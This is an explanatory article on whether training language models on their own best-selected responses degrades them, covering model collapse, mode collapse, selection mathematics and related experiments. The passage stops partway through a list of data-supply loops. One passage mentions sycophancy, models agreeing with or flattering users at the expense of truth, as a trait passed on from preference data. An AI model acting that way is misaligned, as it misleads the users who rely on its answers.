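# Does Training AI on Its Best Responses Degrade It Over Time?

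## What it means to train on the best responses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to answer questions and follow instructions, largely by training it to reproduce good answers. These answers may come from people, from a stronger model, or from the model being trained, which produces several attempts so that a judge (a person, a scoring model or an automatic check) can pick the best. Choosing which responses or documents enter the training data is called curation. Some researchers worry that training a model on its own best responses, if repeated often enough, might narrow the range of what it can produce, build in the judge's mistakes, or lower the quality of its responses.

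### A model is a distribution over responses

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and asking the same question ten times draws ten responses from it. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software draw unlikely tokens more often.

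Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce given example responses. Each step makes the example more probable, and because probabilities must sum to one, something else becomes less probable. Suppose a model has three ways of opening a story, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the training example uses the first. One step of training, with a step size of 1 on the raw scores behind those probabilities, moves them to about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. The other two openings became less probable only because the first became more probable, since the example held no evidence against them. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) call this a significant limitation of the standard training objective, which on small datasets concentrates a model on the few responses it has seen at the expense of other plausible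 ones.

In a real model, unlike the toy model, the same parameters produce every response, so training on one response also raises the probability of similar responses, including responses to other prompts. Without this effect, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would teach a model almost nothing.

### Where the best responses come from

The same prompt can be used with all three sources. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example of a typical request, for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

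The oldest way to get good responses is to have people write them. The InstructGPT team hired 40 contractors to label its data, and the resulting fine-tuning set had about 13,000 training prompts with human-written answers. For the bear prompt, a contractor writes one story, and the model trains to reproduce it.

A stronger model can write the responses instead of a contractor, a practice known as distillation. The developer sends the prompt to the stronger model, may filter the responses, and trains the weaker model on the result. These responses are synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced. Lambert judges that synthetic data has largely replaced human writing for SFT, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

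The third source is the model itself. Suppose it writes four stories about a bear, and a reward model (a model trained to score responses by predicting which ones people prefer) gives them 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Best-of-N selection means generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score, here the second story. Selection alone doesn't change the model, but fine-tuning the model on the selected story does, and this is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers often generate 10 to 30 or more responses, using temperatures of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 so that the responses vary enough for selection to be useful.

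Those four scores are one row of a worked example in Lambert's book, which has five prompts with four responses each. The rule for selecting responses can also change which prompts a model is trained on. Keeping the best response to each prompt leaves every prompt represented, but keeping the five best responses overall keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. Lambert warns in *Lecture 2* that this second rule can tilt the data toward easy prompts.

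For mathematics or code, the judge can be a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs the program, but no such check exists for a story about a bear.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also starts from the model's own scored outputs, but it uses the low-scoring ones too. It makes high-scoring outputs more likely and, in most versions, low-scoring ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model with a method that draws 16 outputs per question, subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the four stories, this gives about −1.2, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.5. Training then makes the second story much more likely, the third slightly more likely and the other two less likely. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from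 another, keeps the model near a reference copy. DeepSeek-AI set that penalty low and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference also changed during training.

Developers mix these sources. The DeepSeek team trained R1 first on thousands of curated examples of readable reasoning, then with RL, then on a selection of the model's own answers together with other data, and finally with more RL. The team also distilled the results into smaller models. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes combining sources within a single step. For some prompts, the current model generates ten candidate answers, and a teacher corrects the wrong ones to make new training answers.

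### One round and a loop

A single round of training uses a fixed set of examples and then stops. In a self-consuming loop, each generation of the model learns at least partly from the outputs of earlier generations. A contractor's bear story doesn't depend on the model, so training on it doesn't create a loop. But when the model trains on the best of its own four stories, that story depends on what the model could already write, and training changes the distribution that the next four come from.

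Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data at round t as a mixture:

D_t = (1 − λ_t) · D_0 + λ_t · p_t

Here D_0 is the distribution of human data, p_t is the current model's distribution, and λ_t is the share of the data that the model made. At λ = 0 there is no loop, and at λ = 1 the model trains only on its own output. The formula has no term for a judge that selects responses. With curation, the model's share of the data comes from a selected part of p_t, which may be better than p_t, narrower, or both. Results about loops without selection therefore don't automatically apply to loops with it.

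Models are commonly trained in loops. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that they could repeat their cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimising against it indefinitely. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful outputs from early RL runs to the SFT data. RL is itself a loop, and a fast one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, generated 8,192 new outputs at a time and trained on them in batches of 512. Over 10,400 training steps, it repeated this loop about 650 times.

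### Three ways to get worse

"Degrade" can mean at least three things. A model can lose variety, so that every bear story has the same plot. It can become less accurate, getting more questions wrong or inventing more facts. Or its outputs can drift toward traits that nobody intended. Lambert names two familiar cases, verbosity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth), both of which pass from preference data into models.

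These three kinds of degradation can occur separately, so a finding about one is little evidence about the other two. A model that used to give five different answers to a sum and now always gives the right one has lost variety but gained accuracy. A model whose answers have doubled in length but are as correct and varied as before has only drifted.

### Collapse, overfitting and forgetting

In model collapse, models trained on earlier models' outputs progressively drift from the original data distribution, losing rare content first. The first experiments to use the term trained models on outputs that nobody had selected for quality. Chance alone can remove rare content. Suppose 2 in 1,000 recipes in a collection are for a regional soup, and a model has learned that proportion exactly. If it generates 1,000 recipes for its successor, the probability that none is for the soup is 0.998^1000,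 or about 13.5%. A successor trained only on such a batch would have no examples of the soup recipe to learn from.

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of answer. It can happen over repeated rounds of training or after a single round of fine-tuning, which might leave a model telling the same bear story over and over.

Overfitting is a failure to generalise. For example, a model may reproduce the solutions to a hundred practice problems but fail when someone changes the numbers. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill during new training, as when a model fine-tuned on English customer-service chats can no longer write decent Portuguese. Xie and Hu attribute forgetting to interference between tasks, and model collapse to recycled data.

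These distinctions are not always clear in practice. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety under SFT to two causes: the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets what it learned in pretraining. The term "model collapse" is also used inconsistently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, including vanishing rare content, variance that shrinks to zero, and the loss of whole modes, which others call mode collapse. They describe two research groups who looked at the same curve, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called it collapse because the error had risen, but the other disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

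### Measuring what a model has lost

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. The formula is H = −Σ p · log₂ p, in bits. If a model gives four story openings a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one opening 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

Some fall in entropy is unavoidable as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a game position offers five moves, of which one is correct. A model that finds it half the time can have at most 2 bits of entropy, with its errors spread evenly over the other four moves. A model that finds it 90% of the time can have at most about 0.67 bits. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) uses a similar maximum to study models fine-tuned to play games, and counts only the shortfall below it as variety lost beyond what accuracy required.

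Text-similarity measures compare the outputs, for example by counting how many distinct short word sequences appear in a batch. They are easy to compute but can mislead. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) points out that independently drawn solutions are often surface variations on one strategy, which this count would score as variety. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured programs' textual similarity to a reference solution and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

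Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems, so it depends on whether the answers are correct and not on how they are worded. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. On one problem, their code-writing model, Codex, had a 0.5% chance of success per sample, so a hundred independent tries would solve it about 39% of the time. Across the test set, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

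The measure matters here because pass@1 can hide a loss. Take two problems and two models:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, chance per try | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Model B, chance per try | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any try, while Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With ten tries, A's chance of failing a given problem falls to 0.5^10, about one in a thousand, but B still solves only half the problems. If training turned A into B, the usual accuracy score would not change, but the model could no longer solve half the problems.

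### The argument for degradation

The case that training on the best responses degrades a model over time rests on four premises:

1. Selection narrows a model.
2. Repetition compounds the narrowing.
3. Judges err, and their errors compound too.
4. What is lost matters, and nothing replaces it.

Fine-tuning a model on only its best responses can make its outputs less varied. This follows from how fine-tuning works, and it has happened in practice. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes programs for graphics chips, trained at first on only the single best verified program per prompt. The model matched the task format better, but its outputs narrowed to a few common templates, so the team switched to a filter that preserved variety.

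An excellent kind of output can vanish because it is never sampled, so the judge never sees it. *RefMix* (2026), a paper on image-type generators, gives the chance that a distinct, high-scoring kind of output with probability p appears at least once among N samples as 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01 and N = 16, that is about 15%. In the other 85% of rounds, training doesn't directly reinforce that kind of output, while rival outputs become more likely. If p falls to 0.005, the chance of appearing drops to about 8%.

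The third premise is about which way the model's responses shift, rather than how much they vary. A judge with a slight bias toward long answers will pick the longer of two equally good ones. The next round then starts from a model that already writes longer answers, and the judge again favors the longer ones. If a judge mistakes confident errors for correct answers, accuracy would fall over successive rounds in the same way.

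The fourth premise, that the change is harmful, combines two claims. The first is that some of the lost material was worth keeping, such as a rare method that solves hard problems or a way of writing that few people share. The second is that no outside source, whether new human data, a different teacher or the original corpus, will restore it. Lambert disputes the second claim for current practice, arguing that human data, diverse teachers, removal of duplicates and strong filters largely let developers avoid the conditions that cause collapse.

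## How repeated selection narrows a model

The first two premises of that argument are that selection narrows a model and that repetition compounds the narrowing. Neither depends on anything specific to language, so a normal curve is enough to show both.

### Selecting from a normal curve

Suppose a model's outputs differ only in quality, and their quality scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each round of training draws a large number of outputs, uses a judge that makes no mistakes to keep the top 10%, and fits a new normal curve to their scores. This curve describes the next model's outputs.

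The cut-off for the top 10% lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The outputs above it have an average score of 1.755 and a standard deviation of about 0.41, so the first round lifts the mean by 1.755 and removes more than half of the spread. The second round does the same thing to a narrower curve and adds only 1.755 × 0.41, or about 0.72. The third adds 0.30. The gains form a geometric series, which sums to

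1.755 / (1 − 0.411) ≈ 2.98

The mean can never rise by more than 2.98 starting standard deviations, however many rounds follow. Three rounds cover 93% of that distance and leave 7% of the original spread. The starting model produces an output more than 2.98 standard deviations above its mean about once in 700 draws. With repeated selection, outputs near that level become typical, and the spread shrinks until further selection has almost no effect.

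Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf (2005) proved a general version of this in *Behaviour of UMDAc algorithm with truncation selection on monotonous functions*, for a search algorithm that refits a normal curve every round. As long as the score keeps rising in one direction, the total distance the curve can move has a limit that depends only on the percentage of samples kept.

Best-of-4 selection is gentler than the top-10% rule. Its first round raises the mean by only 1.03, but the standard deviation falls to 0.70, compared with 0.41 for the top 10%. Its total gain overtakes that of the top-10% rule in the sixth round and approaches 3.4.

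| Rule | Gain in first round | Share of spread kept per round | Limit of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| Best of 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 3.9 |

Milder selection doesn't always lead to a larger total gain. Keeping the top half is the mildest cut-off in the table, and it stalls first. Best-of-4 has an advantage because it lets some mediocre outputs through. An average output beats three random others one time in eight, while a 10% cut-off always discards it. The benefit is clearest with best-of-16, which gains about as much in the first round as the top-10% rule but keeps more of the spread and ends almost a full standard deviation higher.

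### The same problem in optimisation

Researchers in optimisation ran into this narrowing well before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot. The cross-entropy method, which searches for good numerical settings, runs the loop above in more dimensions. It draws candidate settings from a normal distribution, tests them, keeps the best fraction, refits the distribution to those and repeats. A known weakness of the method is that the distribution often shrinks to a point before it reaches a good solution.

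In *Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method*, Szita and Lőrincz (2006) used the method to tune a program that plays Tetris by weighing 21 features of the board, such as the height of each column. In each round, they drew 100 sets of weights, played one game with each and kept the best ten. To counter the shrinkage, they added a fixed amount to the variance after every refit, so that they kept sampling new settings.

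They could run each version only once. Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, ran each version ten times. Without added noise, learning stopped after about 20 rounds, and the programs cleared between 100 and 3,000 rows per game. With constant noise, all ten runs ended between 100,000 and 200,000 rows. Thiery and Scherrer also scored each candidate over several games, which sped up learning but didn't produce better players in the end, so inaccurate scoring was probably not the main obstacle. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same contrast on a small decision problem, with the best 50 of 500 candidates kept. The search settled on a poor solution without noise and found the best one with it, from all three starting points.

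The normal curve shows why such a crude fix works. Selecting the top 10% leaves about 17% of the variance. If each round then adds 0.1, the variance settles at about 0.12 instead of falling to zero, since 0.17 × 0.12 + 0.1 ≈ 0.12. The standard deviation stays near 0.35, and every round raises the mean by about 0.6, with no upper limit. Language models have no single variance to increase, but the nearest equivalents are probably a higher sampling temperature and data from outside the loop.

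### Curation as preference training

A language model's distribution over responses does not follow a normal curve. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how repeated selection changes a distribution of any shape. The work was motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which gives users four images per prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, which later models can train on.

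In their mathematics, the model draws K outputs and a judge picks one. Every output x has a reward r(x), and the judge picks output number k with probability

e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)]

A better output is more likely to win, but it doesn't always. If the four bear stories have rewards of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the best story wins 31% of the time, compared with 25% under random choice. Multiplying all the rewards by 5 makes the judge more decisive, and the best story then wins 58% of the time.

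The next model trains only on the winners. If it reproduces their distribution exactly, the probability of an output x changes like this:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · E[ K · e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over K − 1 rivals) ]

The E stands for an average over possible rivals. The fraction without the K is the chance that x wins its group, and the K is there because x could occupy any of the K places. When K is large, the sum in the denominator comes close to K times the average of e^r across the model's outputs. The two K's cancel, which leaves

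p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t)

Each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r(x), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t rounds, p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)).

That formula also appears in preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly trains a model to maximize average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The exact solution is proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β), which matches the earlier formula when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking and copying therefore give the same model as preference training with β = 0.1, and 50 rounds correspond to β = 0.02, even though the copying model never receives a reward or trains on a rejected output. In this setting, each extra round has the same effect as lowering the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

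Small preferences grow quickly under this rule. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, a person comparing them would still choose the worse one almost half the time. One round multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^0.1, or about 1.105, which raises its share from 50% to 52.5%. After ten rounds its share is 73%. After 50 rounds its odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1, and the worse answer has nearly disappeared.

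### Why the gains run out, and what is left

The same formula shows where each round's improvement comes from. Write w for e^r. Since the update weights every output by w, the new average of w is the old average of w² divided by the old average of w, which works out as

new average = old average + variance / old average

Selection raises the average reward only if the reward varies between outputs. Suppose half of a model's outputs have w = 1 and half have w = 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so one round of selection raises the average by 0.17. Outputs with w = 2 now make up two-thirds of the total, which lowers the variance to 0.22. The next round therefore adds 0.13, and the one after that adds 0.09.

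For groups of any size K, Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round adds at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r. They also showed that the variances over all rounds have a finite sum. Gains under the normal curve were limited in a similar way, because each round's gain was also proportional to the remaining spread.

The loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. It keeps all of these outputs, so the limit is less bleak than the word "collapse" suggests. Two outputs with the same reward get the same multiplier in every round, so the ratio between them never changes. Suppose 30% of a model's answers use one top-scoring method, 10% use another, and the remaining 60% score lower. In the limit, the lower-scoring answers disappear, the first method rises to 75% of answers, and the second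 rises to 25%.

How much variety survives depends on how finely the judge grades. A verifier that only passes or fails a program gives every working program the same score, so in the ideal case every way of writing a working program survives. If a reward model gives one working program 0.80 and another 0.79, repeated selection will eventually eliminate the second, even if nobody cares about the difference. It takes 500 rounds to reach odds of 148 to 1 in favor of the first, and would take fewer rounds if the rewards were on a larger scale.

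For the normal curve, the strength of selection determined how far the mean could go. In the exact version, a more decisive judge or a larger K only gets the model to the same place faster. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) has a similar result for models that retrain on verified outputs. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but the verifier's own knowledge determines where it ends up. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence theorem to judges whose preferences vary at random.

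### Ten rounds on small images

Ferbach and colleagues tested whether a real network behaves this way by training an image generator on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images, and the selection rule kept 2,500 for the next round of training. The rewards came from an image classifier that was right on about 92% of test images.

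In the first experiment, the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. The average reward rose steadily over ten rounds, and by the end the generator produced almost nothing but planes, as the theory predicts.

In the second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned to the image, so the reward didn't target any particular class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal. A classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so the loop favored images from those classes. The team repeated this experiment three times with very similar results.

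In these two experiments, the generator lost variety, while the quality of individual images stayed the same or improved. The FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, rose sharply. That normally indicates worse images, but Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the unequal classes. Precision, which roughly measures how many of the generated images look like real ones, went up.

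The third experiment kept the confidence reward but mixed real images back in at every round, two for every selected output. The classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off, so the real data prevented most of the narrowing without cancelling the improvement.

### How much real data limits the drift

Let s be the number of selected outputs per real image in each round's training data, so that s = 0.5 in the experiment above. If the model fits the mixture exactly, a share 1/(1 + s) of its distribution is a copy of the real data. Every output therefore keeps at least 1/(1 + s) of the probability it has in the real data, however poorly the judge rates it. Even with nine selected outputs for every real example, a rare recipe would keep at least a tenth of its original probability, no matter how many rounds of training follow.

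There is also a ceiling. In the exact update, selection can't multiply any output's probability by more than K in one round, because an output can at most win every group it appears in. From this, Ferbach and colleagues derived a bound on the total drift at any round:

KL divergence from the real data ≤ −log(1 − s(K − 1)), provided that s < 1/(K − 1)

If outputs are selected from groups of four (K = 4) and training uses one selected output for every five real examples (s = 0.2), no output can ever become more than 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as likely as in the real data. The KL divergence stays below 0.92 nats, or about 1.3 bits.

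The condition on s is strict because it effectively requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training data, or about 6% for best-of-16. In the image experiment they made up a third, which would meet the condition only if K were 2. Keeping one image in 20 suggests that K was larger, but the classes still stayed balanced. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so breaking its condition doesn't mean that a model will collapse.

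The real data must also be present in every round. A model trained on human writing only during pretraining, and afterward only on its own selected outputs, would have neither the lower nor the upper bound.

### Two judges who disagree

Fresh real data may be scarce, and adding it dilutes whatever the selection was meant to achieve. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, proposed another way to avoid narrowing, which needs no real data after the start. They replaced the single judge with two whose preferences conflict. For each choice, the first judge decides with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. For large K, the update becomes

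p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [ q · e^r₁(x) / (average of e^r₁) + (1 − q) · e^r₂(x) / (average of e^r₂) ]

Suppose one judge likes funny bear stories and the other likes sad ones. Each gives the other's favourites 5% of the weight (e^r) that it gives its own, and each makes half of the choices. If 90% of the model's stories are funny at the start and the rest are sad, the funny share falls to 65% after one round and 53% after two. The sad stories recover because the judge who likes them picks half of the training data regardless of what the model mostly writes, so each sad story gets a bigger boost when sad stories are rarer.

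This protection comes from letting each judge make whole choices separately. Averaging the two scores into one would remove it, because that would create a single judge, and the model would again converge to whatever scored highest, which might be only one kind of story.

Falahati and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, both kinds of output survive indefinitely, and that the share of the first kind approaches q as the judges' preferences move apart. The proof has three main conditions:

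- The two judges' favourites don't overlap, and the starting model already produces both kinds.
- Leakage is small. Leakage, written κ, is roughly the weight a judge gives to the other's favourites relative to its own. The guarantee requires q to be larger than the first judge's leakage and 1 − q to be larger than the second's.
- Nothing outside the two groups of favourites gains from the process.

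With q = 0.5 and leakage of 0.05 on both sides, the bounds put the long-run share of funny stories between 47% and 53%. With leakage of 0.4, they widen to between 17% and 83%.

The result fails without these conditions. For example, suppose the judge who likes sad stories makes only one choice in ten, and each judge gives the other's favourites a fifth of the weight it gives its own. Once sad stories are rare, their share falls by about a third each round until they die out. A minority preference therefore survives only if it is both distinct enough and frequent enough.

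The third condition excludes compromises. If each judge gives a bittersweet story 60% of the weight it gives its own favourites, the story is neither judge's first choice, but under the same formula its combined support lets it displace both the funny and the sad stories. A compromise takes over if this share is above about half and disappears if it is below. Falahati and colleagues saw this kind of merger in a test with two target points on a plane. The model kept both targets when they were far apart, but collapsed onto the region between them when they were closer than about 2 units.

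They also interpret the final mixture as a fair compromise, because it maximises the product of the two judges' gains, weighted by q (a weighted Nash bargaining solution). This is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because the size of each judge's gain drops out of the proof. The answer is q whatever the judges stand to win or lose, so whoever sets q decides the outcome.

More judges did better in their version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, which ran for 25 rounds. Each judge favoured one class of image. The entropy of the final classes can be converted into the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy, out of an original ten:

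| Judges, used equally often | Equivalent number of classes | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Five judges preserved much more of the original variety than one did, but still only about half. Multiple judges preserve the kinds of output that at least one of them rewards. A further test supports this, using three reward models trained to predict people's taste in images. When the mixture left out the model for aesthetic quality, the variation in aesthetic scores shrank about as much as it did with a single judge.

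### Where the idealisations break

Both sets of theorems assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training reproduces the distribution of selected outputs exactly. No real network satisfies either assumption, so one can narrow more or less than the theorems predict.

Exact fitting is the less realistic of the two. By the formula, an excellent answer with a starting probability of one in a trillion and a reward 0.1 above that of the usual answer catches up after about 276 rounds. In practice the model would never produce it during those rounds, so the judge could never pick it. Equally good answers are also not guaranteed to survive in practice, since a rare top-scoring answer can vanish by chance from a finite sample.

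Narrowing isn't inevitable with exact fitting. If rewards follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and no maximum, each round of multiplying by e^r moves the whole curve up by 1 without changing its width. Ferbach and colleagues rule this case out by assuming a highest possible reward. It also can't happen with a finite K, because the cap on how fast any output can grow keeps the upper tail from filling in. After six rounds of the idealised process, the average reward would be so high that the starting model would reach it only about once in a billion draws, so a set of 50,000 samples would be unlikely to include such an output.

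In a simulation, Falahati and colleagues found that setting K to 256 or more gave almost exactly the same results as an infinitely large K. When K was 16 or 32, closer to the 10 to 30 responses that developers often draw, the model both improved and lost variety more slowly.

The two-judge remedy can fail if the model has too little capacity. Suppose one judge favors outputs near 2 on some scale, the other favors outputs near 8, and each picks half of the training data. A model that can only represent a single normal curve fits this data with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. About two-thirds of its outputs then fall more than one unit away from both targets, and many land in the middle, which neither judge favors. In the test with two target points, Falahati and colleagues used a one-peak model for the first ten rounds and a two-peak model after that, so the later model had the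 right shape to match both targets. A large neural network can represent far more than two peaks, but nobody knows in advance whether it can represent every distinction that matters.

In their image experiment with two judges, one making 30% of the choices (q = 0.3), the generator should in theory have split its output 30/70 between the two favoured classes, which is equivalent to about 1.8 equally common classes. The measured figure was 1.04, so the generator had collapsed almost completely onto the other judge's favoured class. At q = 0.4 it kept more variety, equivalent to 2.2 classes. Leakage in the classifier's scores might explain the shortfall at q = 0.3, or the network may not have fitted the selected images well enough.

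The imperfections of real networks can also help. In the exact version, a model only redistributes probability among outputs it could already produce, so it can't do better than the best of them. In a real network, training on a good answer to one problem can also lead to better answers to other problems, including answers the model had never produced in any sample. The normal curve does this in a simple way, since after each refit it produces some outputs that are better than nearly all the data it was fitted to. The theorems therefore set no hard upper limit on what a language model can gain from its own selected responses.

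Falahati and colleagues' closest test to ordinary chatbot training used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses, judges selected from them, and the model trained on the selection. One judge was a reward model for helpfulness and the other was a safety classifier. Using either judge alone improved that judge's score at the expense of the other's, while alternating between them kept both scores competitive. Alternating also produced more varied wording, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for the single judges. But perplexity on held-out text, which measures how badly a model predicts writing it hasn't trained on, rose in all three versions, by roughly 6 with two judges and 8 to 9 with one.

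## How models trained on unselected copies lose rare content

Rare content disappears over successive generations of models even when each model trains on a random sample of its predecessor's outputs rather than selected ones. Most research on model collapse studies this case. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) attribute the loss to sampling error, limited model capacity and imperfect training, and consider sampling error the main cause.

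### Why a finite sample loses things for good

The regional soup from the earlier example accounts for 2 in 1,000 recipes, so a batch of 1,000 has a 13.5% chance of not including it. If each model learns the proportions in its batch exactly and then generates the next batch of 1,000, the chance that the soup has disappeared rises to about 28% by the second batch and 71% by the tenth. It can't return, because a model trained on a batch without the soup gives it a probability of zero.

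Sampling has no bias against the soup. Its expected share stays at 0.2%, but in seven runs out of ten it has disappeared by the tenth batch, and in the other three it has grown to about 0.7% on average. Shumailov and colleagues show that a process like this always ends with a single outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the soup has a 1 in 500 chance of taking over the whole collection.

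A single normal curve missed both judges' targets because of its limited capacity. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next generation's data come from that curve, which the next model can fit perfectly. The remaining errors come from imperfect training, for example when the optimiser or training objective favors certain solutions. A larger model may not fix either problem, since it can also use its extra capacity to fit the noise in a sample.

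### A normal curve refitted to its own samples

Start with a normal curve that has a variance of 1. Draw 100 samples, fit a new curve by maximum likelihood (choosing the curve under which those samples are most probable), draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since the sample mean sits slightly closer to the samples than the true mean does, the estimate comes out too small on average:

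expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

The expected variance therefore falls by 1% a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates make collapse worse and that correcting them slows it. But correction doesn't prevent collapse, because Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 even with the corrected estimate.

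The variance shrinks in most runs, even though the corrected estimate keeps the expected variance at exactly 1 in every round. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. After 100 rounds, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance with the corrected estimate and about 13% with maximum likelihood.

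Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 samples a round, the expected loss under maximum likelihood is 0.01% a round, so 37% of the original amount remains after 10,000 rounds.

### A language model trained on its own continuations

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using a collection of Wikipedia text called wikitext2. They first fine-tuned the model on the real text. They then cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and used these continuations as the training set for the next generation. Every generation's dataset was the same size, and they ran each experiment five times.

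Shumailov and colleagues measured performance by perplexity on real wikitext2 text. The untuned model scored 115, and fine-tuning on real text lowered this to 34, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. For runs that kept none of the original data, they described the degradation as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The phrase is ambiguous, but a rise from 20 to 28 is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who estimated from the curves that later models' perplexity was 12.5% to 50% higher than the first model's. In other runs, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance degraded only slightly.

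Even without original data, the later models predicted Wikipedia text far better than the untuned model did, but their own writing deteriorated over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with flawed but relevant sentences about architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Overall, the outputs shifted toward text to which the original model assigned high probability, but a growing minority were sequences it would never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases made the models worse, roughly doubling their perplexity.

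The experiment involved some selection because the team generated text with beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations at each step instead of sampling at random. No judge compared the outputs for quality, but beam search favors probable text, which would remove rare phrasing faster than random sampling does. However, every continuation began from a block of real text, so human writing still guided what the models wrote about.

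### Sampling that favors quality

The closest of the early collapse experiments to curation used image generators. Alemohammad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared three ways of supplying data to a loop:

- In a fully synthetic loop, each generation trains only on earlier models' outputs.
- In a synthetic augmentation loop, each generation trains on those outputs plus the same fixed set of real images.
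- In a fresh data loop, each generation also gets new real images.

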